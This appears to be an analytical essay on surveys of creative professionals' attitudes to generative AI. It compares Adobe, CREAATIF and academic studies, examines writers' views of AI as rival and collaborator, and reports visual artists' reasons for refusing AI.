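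Adobe's own data are less positive than that last figure. The company sorted respondents into four groups by attitude. The largest, at 41 percent, was the "Pragmatic Middle", people who were open to AI but not convinced. Two enthusiastic groups together made up 49 percent, and "Deliberate Skeptics" made up the remaining 10 percent. Among professionals, 84 percent were optimistic about their careers, but only 50 percent were excited about AI.

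A companion report, Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), draws on a survey of 1,433 people in the United States and Britain. About 86 percent of working creatives were positive about AI overall, and 46 percent were likely to call it a threat to their profession. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least 32 percent held both views. Adobe considers these views compatible because software can be useful in daily work and still threaten the way a profession is organised.

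That reasoning also partly reconciles Adobe's findings with CREAATIF's. A person asked whether AI has been positive for their work may think about how quickly they finished a poster. When asked about pay, they may think about what the client now offers for one, so they can honestly answer the two questions differently.

In the smaller survey, Adobe sensibly did not tell respondents whose survey it was, which should have made them less inclined to please or punish the company. But 827 of the 1,433 respondents were what Adobe calls creators, a category that includes hobbyists, who have no fees for clients to cut.

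In the body of its report, Adobe gives 84.8 percent as the share of American creative professionals who feel positively about AI's effect on brainstorming, the best-liked use in the survey. In its list of key findings, Adobe presents the same figure as the share who feel positively about AI in general.

The Adobe survey's questions about particular tasks are probably its most useful part. Among American photographers and other photo professionals, 58 percent made substantial use of generative AI to remove distractions from backgrounds, but only 8 percent did so when setting up cameras and lights. Adobe also found that tasks people rated as more creative had similar or higher levels of AI use, contrary to the common assumption that creative people accept AI for chores and resist it for more creative tasks. This finding suits the company, but the individual figures are plausible, since a model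 can suggest ideas for a shoot but can't physically set up equipment.

### Who counts as a creative worker

The surveys disagree partly because they cover different people. An older ArtsJournal post compared two ways of counting American arts graduates. SNAAP found that 64 percent of recent graduates with jobs said their work was relevant to their training, while BFAMFAPhD calculated that only 10 percent of arts graduates earned their living primarily as working artists. The two figures are compatible, since a painting graduate who teaches or designs packaging may find the degree relevant without being a working artist. SNAAP's 52 percent could therefore include people who use a chatbot to draft emails in jobs outside the arts.

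For the National Survey of Artists, the research organisation NORC used an even broader definition, counting people with a dedicated, professionalised practice, however they earned their living. ICPSR's *National Survey of Artists reveals full extent of America's creative workforce* (2025) reports that 18 percent of American adults qualified. This definition is reasonable for studying artistic life, but it includes many people who could lose all their commissions and still support themselves.

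The most extreme results seem to differ mainly because surveys define creative workers differently, so averaging them would reveal nothing about artists. TechRadar's *Nearly all creators admit they use AI tools for work* describes another Adobe survey, in which 86 percent of 16,000 "creators" used generative AI. In a survey of 378 professional visual artists, 85 percent never used it at work.

Surveys of AI use in arts organisations don't necessarily reflect the views of creative workers. *The State of AI & the Arts 2026* (2026), by Capacity Interactive, a consultancy that works with arts organisations, covers 214 arts and culture professionals. It found that most organisations were using AI more than they had a year earlier, and that the increase came from individual staff members rather than from a management plan. But a theatre can count as an adopter because someone in its marketing office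 writes newsletters with a chatbot, whatever its actors and designers think of AI.

Some creative workers may also hide their use of AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had an automated interviewer question 125 creative professionals. The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds* reports that most worried about being judged for using AI and many hid it from colleagues. If some would also hide it on a questionnaire, surveys will understate use, particularly when a union or professional association sends the questionnaire. Recruitment through unions and respondents' embarrassment would then both lower CREAATIF's figure for use, while a vendor's survey of its likely customers would tend to overstate use.

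### How the wording changes the answer

"AI" covers a lot of software. Most programs for digital art and graphic design now include some form of it, as Creative Bloq notes, but not necessarily the text-to-image generation that causes most of the controversy. An illustrator who would never generate a picture but uses AI to transcribe meetings would have to answer yes when asked about using AI at work. Brewer and colleagues avoided this problem in their survey of the American public by asking specifically about image generators. Surveys of workers would be easier to compare if they did the same, or asked about one task at a time.

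Some survey questions contain the "tool" framing. For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), a study of how Chinese painters' attitudes changed over time, researchers asked participants to rate from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with the statement "I view generative AI as a tool that can assist creative work." The team had tested its questions on three painters to check that the language was neutral, but someone who expected AI to replace them could still have agreed completely. Many people would also agree with the nearest opposite statement, that AI is a threat to painters' work.

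A British survey, by contrast, used a question slanted against AI. Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports that 78 percent of creative professionals surveyed by the University of Exeter's DIGIT Lab agreed that AI-generated work "often feels homogenised and less likely to connect with audiences". The question combines two claims, so a respondent who thinks that AI pictures all look alike but that audiences don't mind has no good answer. The survey's comparison between occupations is more informative, provided that everyone saw the same wording. Among designers, 81 percent said that AI dulled creativity, compared with 63 percent of writers and journalists.

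Researchers may count answers differently even when their questions seem to be about the same thing. Adobe's first report says that video professionals were the most likely to see AI as a professional threat, at 26 percent. Its second report gives 46 percent for American creative professionals as a whole. An average can't be higher than the highest group in it, so unless the samples were very different, Adobe must have asked different questions or counted the answers differently. Perhaps one figure includes everyone who agreed and the other only those who agreed strongly.

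The two Adobe reports also differ on training data. About three-quarters of professionals in the second report agreed that developers shouldn't train models on artists' work without consent. In the first, the highest figure for any occupation was 48 percent, among illustrators and artists. Someone arguing for stricter copyright law would naturally quote the second report, and a lobbyist for AI companies the first.

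Answers also depend on whether a question is about the past or the future. In the CREAATIF survey, 49 percent said that AI had made their work less meaningful, and 68 percent expected that it would. Similarly, 14 percent said that productivity had already fallen, and 33 percent expected it to fall. The threat claim is largely a prediction, so surveys about the future will find more support for it than surveys about what has happened so far.

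### Are newcomers keener on AI?

*Perceptions and integration of generative artificial intelligence in creative practices and industries* (Tsao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, selected from 2,393 search results. The papers covered visual art and design, writing, the performing arts, and architecture and related fields. The review found ambivalence in all four areas and concluded that career stage shaped this ambivalence "dramatically". People at entry level were enthusiastic or at least pragmatic, and saw generative AI as an extension of the digital tools they already had. Senior people feared that it would devalue the expertise they had spent their careers acquiring.

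Adobe's first report found nearly the reverse. Only 39 percent of American professionals aged 18 to 24 were excited about AI, compared with 54 percent of those aged 25 to 34. Among creators, excitement kept rising with age, from 39 percent of the youngest group to 73 percent of those aged 45 and over.

The figures for experience are even harder to reconcile with the idea that newcomers are keen. Of professionals with one or two years in the job, 39 percent were excited and 18 percent used AI daily. Both figures were highest among people with six to nine years' experience, at 54 and 47 percent. Excitement declined after ten years. That decline fits Tsao and colleagues' account of sceptical veterans, as does CREAATIF's finding that 71 percent of people with more than 21 years' experience reported less job security.

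Some of the conflict arises because "newcomer" can describe people in very different positions. Adobe also surveyed 3,300 people in eleven countries who were training to move into creative work within two years. Among the Americans, 77 percent rated generative AI as very or extremely important to their future creative careers. But 93 percent of the Americans were switching from other occupations, such as engineering, accounting and business management. An accountant learning to edit video may be taking up the work because AI has made it easier to enter, while a new illustration graduate has just spent years learning skills that clients may now be less willing to pay for.

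The studies also measure different feelings. Tsao and colleagues say junior staff regard AI as an ordinary part of the software, but someone can do that without being excited about it. The review also lists the loss of entry-level jobs among visual artists' main concerns, so even the papers it covers report worry as well as enthusiasm among junior staff.

In a survey by Wondercraft, which sells AI software for making audio, 41.8 percent of creators under 25 used AI throughout their workflow, compared with 43.2 to 44.2 percent in the older age groups up to 54. Digiday, which reported the survey, describes the youngest group's use as significantly lower, but a difference of about two percentage points is too small to lend much support to any theory, including the one Digiday mentions, that young people can't afford the best tools.

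In CREAATIF, respondents aged 30 and under were the most likely to have used AI. They were also the most likely to say that it had harmed their health and wellbeing, yet 26 percent said it had made their work more meaningful, a noticeably higher share than among older respondents. This age group had only 33 people, so 26 percent is about nine of them.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. The last papers in the review came out in March 2025, and Adobe did the fieldwork for its second report in April 2026. Junior workers could have lost their enthusiasm in between as they looked for jobs. To find out, researchers would need to survey the same people more than once, but Adobe describes its survey as a snapshot. A snapshot also leaves out anyone who has already left the profession. If the unhappiest designers tend to leave within five years, those with six to nine years' experience will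 look contented regardless of how AI has affected them.

Current evidence that experienced creative workers are sceptical of generative AI is stronger than evidence that beginners are eager about it. Adobe and CREAATIF recruited very different samples, and both found more unease among people with long careers. Findings about beginners vary with how a survey defines them and what it asks.

### Differences between fields

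Tsao and colleagues also rated how far workers in each field had adopted generative AI. "High" means widespread, regular use, and "low" means limited use or active resistance.

| Field | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual art and design | Digital art, graphic design, concept art | Fashion and industrial design | Traditional fine art, specialised craft |
| Writing | Content marketing, editorial support | Technical writing, genre fiction, experimental poetry | Literary fiction, personal essays, traditional poetry |
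| Performing arts | Electronic music, experimental dance, audio engineering | Contemporary music, voice work | Classical music, dramatic theatre, traditional dance |

Architecture and urban planning came out as moderate to high. There is as much variation within rows as between them, so a survey that reports one figure for "writers" or "performers" averages people who have little in common. Commercial work is mostly on the left of the table, while fields that value physical skill, cultural authenticity or a personal voice tend to be on the right.

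To explain the pattern, Tsao and colleagues propose a model with two dimensions. The first is how far people can codify a field's knowledge, or write it down as explicit rules or examples. The opposite is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and often can't put into words. The second dimension is how physical the output is, ranging from a lasting object to something digital or fleeting.

A potter would be near one corner of the model. Potters learn by touch when a wall of clay is about to collapse, and they sell solid objects, so AI that produces text and images can help them with little beyond ideas for decoration. Someone who writes product descriptions for an online shop would be in the opposite corner, because the shop can set out most of what it wants in a style guide, thousands of earlier examples exist, and the finished work is text. The ratings fit the model in both cases,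 with specialised craft rated low and content marketing high.

But the potter and the copywriter differ in both how codified their knowledge is and whether their output is physical, so comparing them can't show which matters more. An architect and a literary novelist make a better test. Much of an architect's knowledge is in building codes and engineering formulas, and the result is a building. A novelist delivers a digital file, but nobody has managed to write down the rules for an original voice. In the ratings, architects are keener on AI than novelists, the opposite of what we would expect if physical output were the main obstacle. This suggests that codified knowledge matters more.

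Even this pattern has exceptions. Architects use generative AI most for early concept images and less for detailed design and construction documents, which are more rule-bound, possibly because mistakes matter less in a concept image. In experimental dance, the reviewers rated use as high even though dancers' knowledge is highly tacit, because some choreographers value a model's glitches as a source of movements they wouldn't have thought of. Live dance is also hard to place on the second dimension because it is entirely physical but doesn't last beyond the performance.

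So far, the model is only a useful way to organise what researchers have found. Tsao and colleagues reviewed only papers in English, did not give better studies more weight, and proposed the model as a starting point for later research. The model also leaves out who is paying. Two illustrators with identical skills would be at the same point in it, even if one earned a salary and the other worked for clients who could generate their own pictures.

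Perhaps for that reason, the model doesn't predict job security very well. It implies that performers should feel fairly safe, because their work relies on tacit knowledge and live presence. But in CREAATIF, 82 percent of people in the performing arts said that AI had reduced their job security, nearly as many as in translation. Some of the theatre people and musicians in SNAAP's film do feel fairly safe, and hope that audiences will turn to live shows as one of the few things they can still be sure humans made.

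The difference may lie in what performers are paid for. CREAATIF's category includes anyone who acts, and actors sell recordings as well as live performances. AI can already narrate an audiobook, but it can't yet do an actor's work on stage. One voice artist told the project that clients now expect performances to be cheap enough to compete with voice-generating software.

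## Writers who see AI as both rival and collaborator

Surveys suggest that many creative workers find AI both useful and threatening, but most of the evidence comes from combining percentages from separate questions. A better test is to measure two supposedly opposite perceptions in the same people and check whether one falls as the other rises. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) did this with 403 professional writers in the United States in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*. They preregistered the study, recording their plans in advance.

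### Measuring the two perceptions separately

The researchers recruited writers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to work full-time in a field focused on writing. Sixteen percent worked in marketing and 14 percent in publishing, but only 8 percent in the arts, so the sample represents copywriters better than novelists.

One scale measured rivalry, the perception that AI is an opponent to outperform. Writers rated six statements from 1 to 7, such as "I consider Generative AI to be a rival at work." The researchers adapted three of the statements from Gavin Kilduff's scale for rivalries between people. The scale's concept of rivalry came from *AI Rivalry as a Craft* (Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov, 2025), an interview study with 25 writers.

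The other scale measured collaboration with three statements, such as "To achieve positive results in work, I must collaborate with Generative AI." Because of the word "must," the scale may partly measure dependence. A copywriter who resents AI could still agree completely if their agency insists on using it.

A single scale from negative to positive, which most surveys would have used, can hide mixed feelings, as Stapels and Eyssel (2021) showed in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*. In their pilot study, 39 people rated words from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). "Robot" averaged 4.03 and "stapler" 4.10. In the main experiment, with 45 people, ratings of the two words were again equivalent, but participants reported far more mixed feelings about robots than about staplers.

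### How the answers combined

Varanasi and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the writers into four groups, putting those with similar pairs of scores together. The algorithm picks four real respondents as representatives and assigns everyone else to the one whose scores are closest to theirs.

| Group | Writers | Average rivalry | Average collaboration | Collaboration minus rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
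| Low on both | 65 (16%) | 2.66 | 3.86 | 1.20 |
| Collaboration only | 108 (27%) | 2.66 | 6.33 | 3.67 |
| Rivalry only | 84 (21%) | 4.37 | 2.53 | −1.84 |
| High on both | 146 (36%) | 4.86 | 5.67 | 0.81 |

The largest group of writers scored high on seeing AI as both a rival and a collaborator. "High" and "low" are relative, though. The midpoint of each scale is 4, so the typical writer in this group agreed only mildly that AI was a rival, and the typical writer in the group that scored low on both was close to neutral about collaboration.

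Poets and authors were more often in the rivalry-only group, while technical writers, business writers and editors who work on search rankings were mostly in the two groups high in collaboration. Most union members were also in those two groups, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked unions with resistance to AI. Some occupations had few participants, so these patterns are tentative.

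The percentages don't estimate how common each combination is among American writers, because the researchers used screening questions about AI's overall effect on their work to deliberately recruit people with positive and negative views. The researchers also chose to keep four groups because their theory called for every combination of high and low, although three groups scored slightly better on a standard measure of how well groups are separated (0.39 versus 0.37).

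The most direct test of whether rivalry and collaboration are opposites is the correlation between the two scales, which would be −1 if they were perfect opposites. Varanasi and colleagues don't report it, but the average and spread of both scores in each group imply that it is between about −0.4 and 0.2 for the whole sample, depending on how the scores vary together within the groups. Even at −0.4, writers' rivalry scores would account for only about a sixth of the variation in their collaboration scores.

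The recruitment method probably doesn't explain this weak relationship. Seeking out people with clearly positive or clearly negative views should, if anything, have made the two perceptions look more like opposites than they are.

### What went with each perception

Two perceptions could be statistically separate without the difference mattering much for anyone's work. The researchers therefore asked about several outcomes.

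The main measure was job crafting, a term from management research for the changes workers make to their own jobs. Task crafting means changing what one does, relational crafting means changing whom one deals with, and cognitive crafting means changing how one thinks about the role. The researchers also distinguished approach crafting, which expands the job in ways a person likes, from avoidance crafting, which cuts back the parts they dislike. One of the statements used to measure job crafting was "I have been changing my tasks so that they are more challenging."

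Writers also reported how much effort they now put into 21 skills compared with before they used AI, a measure the researchers call skill maintenance. Some of the skills were tacit, such as managing time and planning a piece of writing. Finally, writers rated their productivity and job satisfaction.

For each outcome, the researchers fitted a regression to estimate how the outcome varies with rivalry when collaboration stays the same, and vice versa. They also adjusted for age, sex and education. The table gives standardised coefficients, which express every scale in standard deviations. The 0.48 for task crafting means that writers who scored one standard deviation (1.7 points) higher on collaboration scored 0.48 standard deviations (about half a point) higher on task crafting. Asterisks mark results that chance alone would rarely produce.

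| Outcome | Rivalry | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Task crafting | 0.22* | 0.48* |
| Relational crafting | 0.30* | 0.23* |
| Cognitive crafting | 0.23* | 0.38* |
| Approach crafting | 0.27* | 0.35* |
| Avoidance crafting | 0.21* | 0.38* |
| Skill maintenance, overall | 0.23* | 0.08 |
| Cognitive skills | 0.14* | 0.13* |
| Writing skills | 0.21* | 0.00 |
| Social skills | 0.24* | 0.07 |
| Tacit skills | 0.23* | 0.08 |
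| Productivity | 0.05 | 0.31* |
| Job satisfaction | 0.01 | 0.19* |

Writers who scored higher on seeing AI as a rival, or on seeing it as a collaborator, reported more of every kind of job crafting. Seeing AI as a rival was associated with more effort on all four types of skill, while seeing it as a collaborator was associated with more effort only on cognitive skills, such as generating and evaluating ideas. Only seeing AI as a collaborator was associated with productivity and satisfaction.

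Rivalry wasn't associated with lower satisfaction, although the researchers had predicted that it would be. It was associated with both approach crafting and avoidance crafting, whereas they had expected only approach crafting, on the theory that people who want to beat a rival don't back away.

This second result matters because seeing AI as a rival isn't quite the same as seeing it as a threat. Someone who expects AI to wipe out their profession may see no point in competing with it. *AI-induced job crafting* (Qiao, 2026), a review of 15 studies of how workers adjust to AI, found that those who judged AI a threat tended towards avoidance crafting, while those who judged it an opportunity tended towards approach crafting. The rivalry scale may capture some of each judgement. The survey of writers therefore tests "rival versus collaborator" directly and "tool versus threat" only indirectly.

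### Why a single score fails

Suppose a researcher insists on one scale and gives each writer a single score, collaboration minus rivalry. An equation that predicts an outcome from that score looks like this:

Z = b₀ + b₁(C − R) + e

The equation Z = b₀ + b₁(C − R) + e predicts an outcome, Z, from a score calculated as collaboration (C) minus rivalry (R). The constant b₀ is the predicted outcome when the score is zero, b₁ is how much the predicted outcome changes with each point of the score, and e is whatever the equation fails to predict. Multiplying out the bracket gives b₁C − b₁R, so the equation forces collaboration and rivalry to have coefficients of the same size and opposite signs. Edwards (2007), in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, points out that this is an assumption, and that researchers can test it by giving each measure its own coefficient.

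The writers' answers don't fit the assumption that rivalry and collaboration are opposite ends of a single scale. Task crafting was 0.32 raw points higher for each extra point of perceived collaboration and 0.20 higher for each extra point of perceived rivalry. On a single scale, it would have to be 0.32 lower for each extra point of rivalry. None of the twelve outcomes in the table has a negative coefficient for either perception.

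The coefficients could also have the same sign because some people agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire. They would score high on rivalry, collaboration and job crafting alike. The researchers excluded people who gave the same answer to question after question, but this removes only the most extreme cases. However, a habit of agreeing should also have linked rivalry to productivity and satisfaction, because writers rated similar statements for those outcomes. Those coefficients are close to zero, so the habit can't easily explain the whole pattern.

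On a single score, a writer who scores 6 on both scales and a writer who scores 2 on both each get zero, even though the first is closest to the group high on both and the second to the group low on both. Those two groups' averages are relatively close, at 0.81 and 1.20, while the other two groups average 3.67 and −1.84. A researcher with only the single score would expect the high-on-both and low-on-both groups to behave in much the same way, with the low-on-both group perhaps slightly more productive because its average is nearer the collaboration end.

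Writers who strongly saw AI as both a rival and a collaborator scored 0.46 points higher on productivity on the seven-point scale, after the usual adjustments. They also scored 0.87 points higher on task crafting, 0.84 on cognitive crafting and 0.78 on relational crafting. These differences are large, given that answers typically varied by about a point between writers.

### The response surface

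The regressions above assume that each extra point of rivalry or collaboration matters equally, whatever a writer's other score. To relax this assumption, Varanasi and colleagues turned to response surface analysis. According to The Change Lab's *Foundations of Response Surface Analysis for Congruence Hypothesis* (2025), a tutorial on the method, Box and Wilson introduced it in 1951 to find the best conditions for chemical processes. Engineers have since used it to find the combination of acidity and chemical dose that removes the most cloudiness from water. For the writers, we can picture a map on which rivalry increases to the east, collaboration increases to the north, and the height of the ground is the outcome. The formula for the height is:

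Z = b₀ + b₁R + b₂C + b₃R² + b₄RC + b₅C² + e

- Z is the outcome, such as job crafting.
- R and C are a writer's rivalry and collaboration scores, minus the sample average for each.
- b₀ is the predicted outcome for a writer who is average on both, before adjusting for age, sex and education.
- b₁ and b₂ are the slopes for rivalry and collaboration at that average point.
- b₃ and b₅ show whether each slope gets steeper or flatter as the score rises.
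- b₄ shows whether the slope for one perception depends on the level of the other.
- e is the error, the part of a writer's answer that the formula doesn't predict.

We can compare hypothetical writers using the coefficients for overall job crafting: b₁ = 0.216, b₂ = 0.200, b₃ = 0.024, b₄ = −0.042 and b₅ = −0.024.

A writer who is one point below average on both perceptions has the same collaboration-minus-rivalry score as a writer who is one point above average on both. But setting both R and C to −1 in the formula puts the first writer's job crafting 0.46 points below the average writer's, while setting both to 1 puts the second's 0.37 points above it, a gap of 0.83.

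A writer who is one point above average on rivalry and one point below on collaboration differs by four points on the single score from a writer with the reverse pattern. Yet the formula predicts almost the same job crafting for both, with a gap of 0.03. The single score measures only the difference between the two perceptions, which hardly affects job crafting, and omits their total, which matters more.

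A single score would do less badly for satisfaction, since its low-rivalry, high-collaboration end is where the researchers found the most satisfied writers.

The results shouldn't be read as showing whether writers do best when their rivalry and collaboration scores match, although the method is often used for questions of that kind, such as whether people do best when a job has as much variety as they want. The Change Lab warns that subtracting averages makes "equal" scores harder to interpret. The average writer scored 3.81 on rivalry and 4.90 on collaboration, so a writer one point above average on both has unequal raw scores of 4.81 and 5.90.

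Varanasi and colleagues also write that combining the two perceptions boosts their association with the outcomes. This is true in the sense that writers high on both reported more job crafting than writers high on one, but misleading if it suggests that the perceptions strengthen each other. That would require a positive b₄, which was negative for job crafting and either negative or indistinguishable from zero for the other outcomes. Each perception is associated with more job crafting, but their combined association is slightly smaller than the sum of the two. Wiesenfeld's own summary that rivalry and collaboration "don't cancel each other out", quoted in NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026), is more accurate.

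The curved terms add little to what a straight line for each of the two scales already explains. They raised the share of variation the model explained by two percentage points for job crafting, to 36 percent, and by about three points for productivity, to 15 percent. They made no reliable difference for skill maintenance.

### Do collaborators lose their skills?

The paper's coefficients don't support its abstract's claim that collaboration comes "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration", which NYU Tandon repeats in describing strong collaborators as investing less in their own skills. A negative coefficient would indicate deterioration, but the coefficient for collaboration and overall skill maintenance was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. For writing skills, it was zero to three decimal places.

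Writers in the collaboration-only group put less effort into their skills than writers who scored high on both rivalry and collaboration. But they put in about the same effort as writers who scored low on both, so there's little sign that collaborating reduced their effort. The survey measured reported effort, not ability, and the average answer was 4.59. If 4 meant no change, as the wording of the question suggests, writers were, on average, working slightly harder on these skills than before.

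Some of the written answers suggest that people moved in opposite directions, which an average can hide. A business writer in digital marketing had cut back on learning new skills because "I could easily rely on AI to perform it for me". An editor in advertising, whose colleagues now draft with AI, was "almost putting in more effort than before to humanize the copy". Both people work with AI, and opposite responses like theirs could combine to produce a coefficient near zero. The worry about lost skills is reasonable for the business writer, but this survey doesn't show that that writer is typical.

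Rivalry was associated with more skill maintenance across the whole sample, but the rivalry-only group did not differ reliably from the group low on both rivalry and collaboration. This may be partly because the rivalry-only group scored 1.33 points lower on collaboration. For task crafting, where the coefficients are largest, the regression predicts that this lower score would more than cancel the effect of the group's higher rivalry.

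A survey taken at one moment can't show whether these perceptions change how writers work. A writer who gets good results from AI may then start calling it a collaborator. Writers who scored high on collaboration were also more likely to say that their employer encouraged AI, which might raise both their collaboration scores and their sense of being productive. The survey measured productivity only as writers perceived it, with statements such as "I managed my time well", so it doesn't show that anyone wrote more or better copy.

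The researchers nevertheless recommend that designers add small obstacles to AI tools, such as questions that make a writer stop and reflect, to encourage rivalry. NYU Tandon reports that the researchers are building prototypes. An experiment with the prototypes could show whether the obstacles lead writers to practise their skills more. It would also need to measure rivalry again afterwards, because a writer can reflect on a draft without seeing the software as an opponent.

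### Writers who refuse AI

The published description of the sample doesn't make clear how much these 403 writers used AI. One row is labelled as AI use for writing, and everyone answered 4 or higher out of 7, with 4 meaning a significant amount of time. If the label is right, every participant used AI substantially. But the caption describes the same row as time spent writing, which seems more plausible, since a quarter of the sample answered "all my time". The researchers also acknowledge that some writers high in rivalry might have tried AI without using it at work.

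The study was aimed at writers who worked with AI in some capacity, and its question about skills assumes that the respondent has used it. The researchers add that Prolific tends to attract people who are favourable to AI. People who refuse to use AI are therefore either missing or rare in the sample, though they are numerous elsewhere. Of the 1,481 writing professionals whom Bernoff (2025) surveyed, about four in ten used AI less than "sometimes", and Bernoff describes the non-users as "actively hostile". Most of the artists surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) never used generative AI in their work, and 92 percent strongly disliked it.

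The study shows that writers can resent AI and still use it. Both groups high in rivalry reported more experience with AI than the group low in both rivalry and collaboration. An editor would often be wrong to assume that the keenest AI user in the office is the most contented, or that a colleague who complains about AI knows little about it.

The study can't show how refusing AI affects skills, productivity or satisfaction, or where writers who refuse it would fall on the two scales. A novelist who refuses AI to prove that a human can write better would presumably score high on rivalry. Another might refuse because developers trained the models on books without permission, and might think the output too poor to compete with. That novelist could score low on both scales and end up in the same group as a technical writer with no strong opinion about AI. Among writers who use AI, separate scales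 for rivalry and collaboration avoid grouping people with different attitudes together, but the same problem could return with those who refuse it on principle.

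## How workers refuse, limit and delegate to AI, and who pressures them

Harry Jiang, Jordan Taylor and William Agnew surveyed 378 visual artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Of these artists, 85 percent never used generative AI in their work, 88 percent never used it to make images, and 99 percent disliked it.

Jiang and colleagues recruited these artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They found 35 through a professional convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 answered invitations on social media and had to supply evidence, such as a portfolio, that they were professionals. Anyone who had earned any money from visual art could take part, including illustrators, videographers and tattoo artists. Three-quarters of the participants made their living mainly from visual art.

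Refusal is a deliberate decision not to use generative AI or not to let one's work train it, so an artist who never uses AI at work has not necessarily refused it. Luccioni and LaCroix write that 85 percent of these artists "completely refused to use it at all", but the question covered only use at work, and some of them may have had no use for it. The near-universal dislike of AI suggests that most had decided not to use it. Some of the artists who did use AI did not use it on their pictures. One designer asked ChatGPT for keywords to help sell products on Amazon, and a 3D artist used AI to transcribe meetings.

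Jiang and colleagues say that their findings don't represent all professional visual artists. Most respondents lived in the United States, Canada or Europe, and the questionnaire was in English. The invitation described a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which may have attracted people with strong complaints. The invitation also spread through the online contacts of Jiang, who is a professional illustrator, and artists who dislike AI may well follow one another. Checking portfolios can't correct for any of this. The survey is good evidence that many working artists reject AI, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of their share of the profession.

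### Clients and employers pull in different directions

Thirty-two percent of the artists said their clients or superiors neither encouraged nor discouraged their use of generative AI. The rest were split about evenly between those who were encouraged and those who were discouraged. Some who answered "neither" still faced pressure, because artists chose that option when their clients disagreed with one another. One illustrator's publishing clients strictly forbade AI, while the advertising clients were more relaxed about it.

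The artists whose clients discouraged AI were mostly freelancers or people who dealt directly with customers. Their clients worried about copyright, quality and reputation, and some about confidentiality. Many fan conventions ban AI pictures from artists' stalls, and other artists help enforce the ban. A scientific illustrator wrote that "Art Directors will blacklist immediately" anyone caught with AI art.

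Encouragement to use AI came more often from employers in formal workplaces, who expected it to save time. One respondent's former boss had said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". The respondent said that every department that tried AI reported that it did some things well enough and others much worse, but the instruction remained in place. An animator said AI was so strongly encouraged "that it feels mandatory".

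A third of the artists said that clients and employers now expected work sooner, while 65 percent had seen no change. Only 15 percent used AI, so if nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 18 percent did not use it but were still expected to deliver sooner.

The same arithmetic shows that encouragement often fails. If about 34 percent of the artists had clients or bosses who encouraged AI, at least 19 percent of the artists were encouraged but never used it. The artists who did use AI, whether under pressure or by choice, rarely liked it. Since 15 percent used AI and 99 percent disliked it, at least 14 percent used it despite disliking it.

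AI also reaches artists who have decided against it. Forty-five percent came across AI-generated images in their practice every day, sometimes because a client had sent one as a starting point. An artist who redraws such an image by hand can truthfully report never using AI, even though a model generated the composition. Software companies also add AI features to programs artists already own. One graphic designer had avoided updating Photoshop for "ages" and kept having to switch features off. An illustrator stopped using Adobe's programs entirely, fearing the company would train models on pictures made for clients.

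### Reasons the threat frame leaves out

In most respects, these artists fit the threat frame. Eighty percent believed they were competing with generative AI, and three-quarters said it had made their job or supply of clients less secure. Refusal is also one of the frame's remedies. But their reasons for refusing are more varied than those in the frame, and some would remain even if no one ever lost a commission to AI.

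Lack of consent is one reason workers refuse AI. An illustrator who had experimented with Midjourney and another image generator during testing stopped after learning that the developers had used artists' work without permission. That was reason enough for this illustrator to stop, whereas in the threat frame it is mainly part of what makes losing a livelihood unjust.

Another illustrator tried to make still images and short animations with AI and never got a usable result. This reason for giving up on AI arguably belongs to the tool frame, since the illustrator judged AI by what it could do. An artist who gives up for this reason might return to AI if it improved.

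Some artists choose clients who hire them partly because they don't use AI, so a reputation for refusing it helps them earn a living. This fits neither the "tool" nor the "threat" frame comfortably. An illustrator and printmaker reported that the spread of AI pictures "just brought me more customers", who turned out to care about handmade things. Seventeen percent of respondents felt positive about AI's effect on the future of their career. Some expected audiences to value human work more, some thought AI's impact on their field would pass, and others trusted their own ability to adapt.

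The threat frame does cover pay, which many of the artists worried about. Jiang and colleagues gathered most of the reasons from optional written comments and didn't report how many people gave each one, so their survey can't show which matters most. Anyone proposing a remedy would want to know, because a better model might satisfy the illustrator who couldn't get a usable picture but would make things worse for an artist worried about being undercut.

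### Refusing when there is little income at stake

Studying artists who earn little from their art helps separate objections to AI from fears about income. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. Only one lived mainly from art, though several others occasionally sold pieces. Jordan Taylor, who led the study, also worked on the survey of visual artists.

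The invitation asked for people with positive or negative attitudes, but nine of the 15 participants disliked generative AI, four were neutral and only two liked it. Eight never used it, six used it rarely and one used it sometimes. Attitude and use didn't always match. One crafter was neutral about AI but had never used it, while a participant who embroidered and wrote fan fiction had used it despite strongly disliking it.

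The embroiderer once asked ChatGPT to explain a technical concept and felt guilty afterwards. Using it seemed "almost a type of betrayal to my values", because developers had trained it on people's work without consent and AI had taken jobs from artists. An illustrator in the study had never used AI and called this a "deliberate" decision, also because of the lack of consent. Both were acting partly on behalf of other artists, which the researchers interpret as solidarity, drawing on a queer theorist's account of refusal as a way to build a different kind of community.

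Many of the participants also made art as gifts, or to raise money for causes, and valued the relationships involved. One who gave pottery to friends had stopped posting art online and shared it only in person. That keeps new work away from companies that collect images from the web, but a freelance illustrator who finds clients through an online portfolio could hardly do the same. The embroiderer had seen fan fiction writers put notices above their stories asking companies not to train on them, but doubted that this would stop anybody. Some visual artists alter their images with software such as Glaze, to hinder models from copying their style, or Nightshade, to damage models trained on the images.

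Some workers refused only certain uses of AI. A science fiction writer would never let AI write her stories, but had used it to look things up and to edit letters pitching them. Several participants were more comfortable with people using AI for personal use than for profit. One musician thought artists wouldn't be talking about being replaced if they didn't depend on art for a living.

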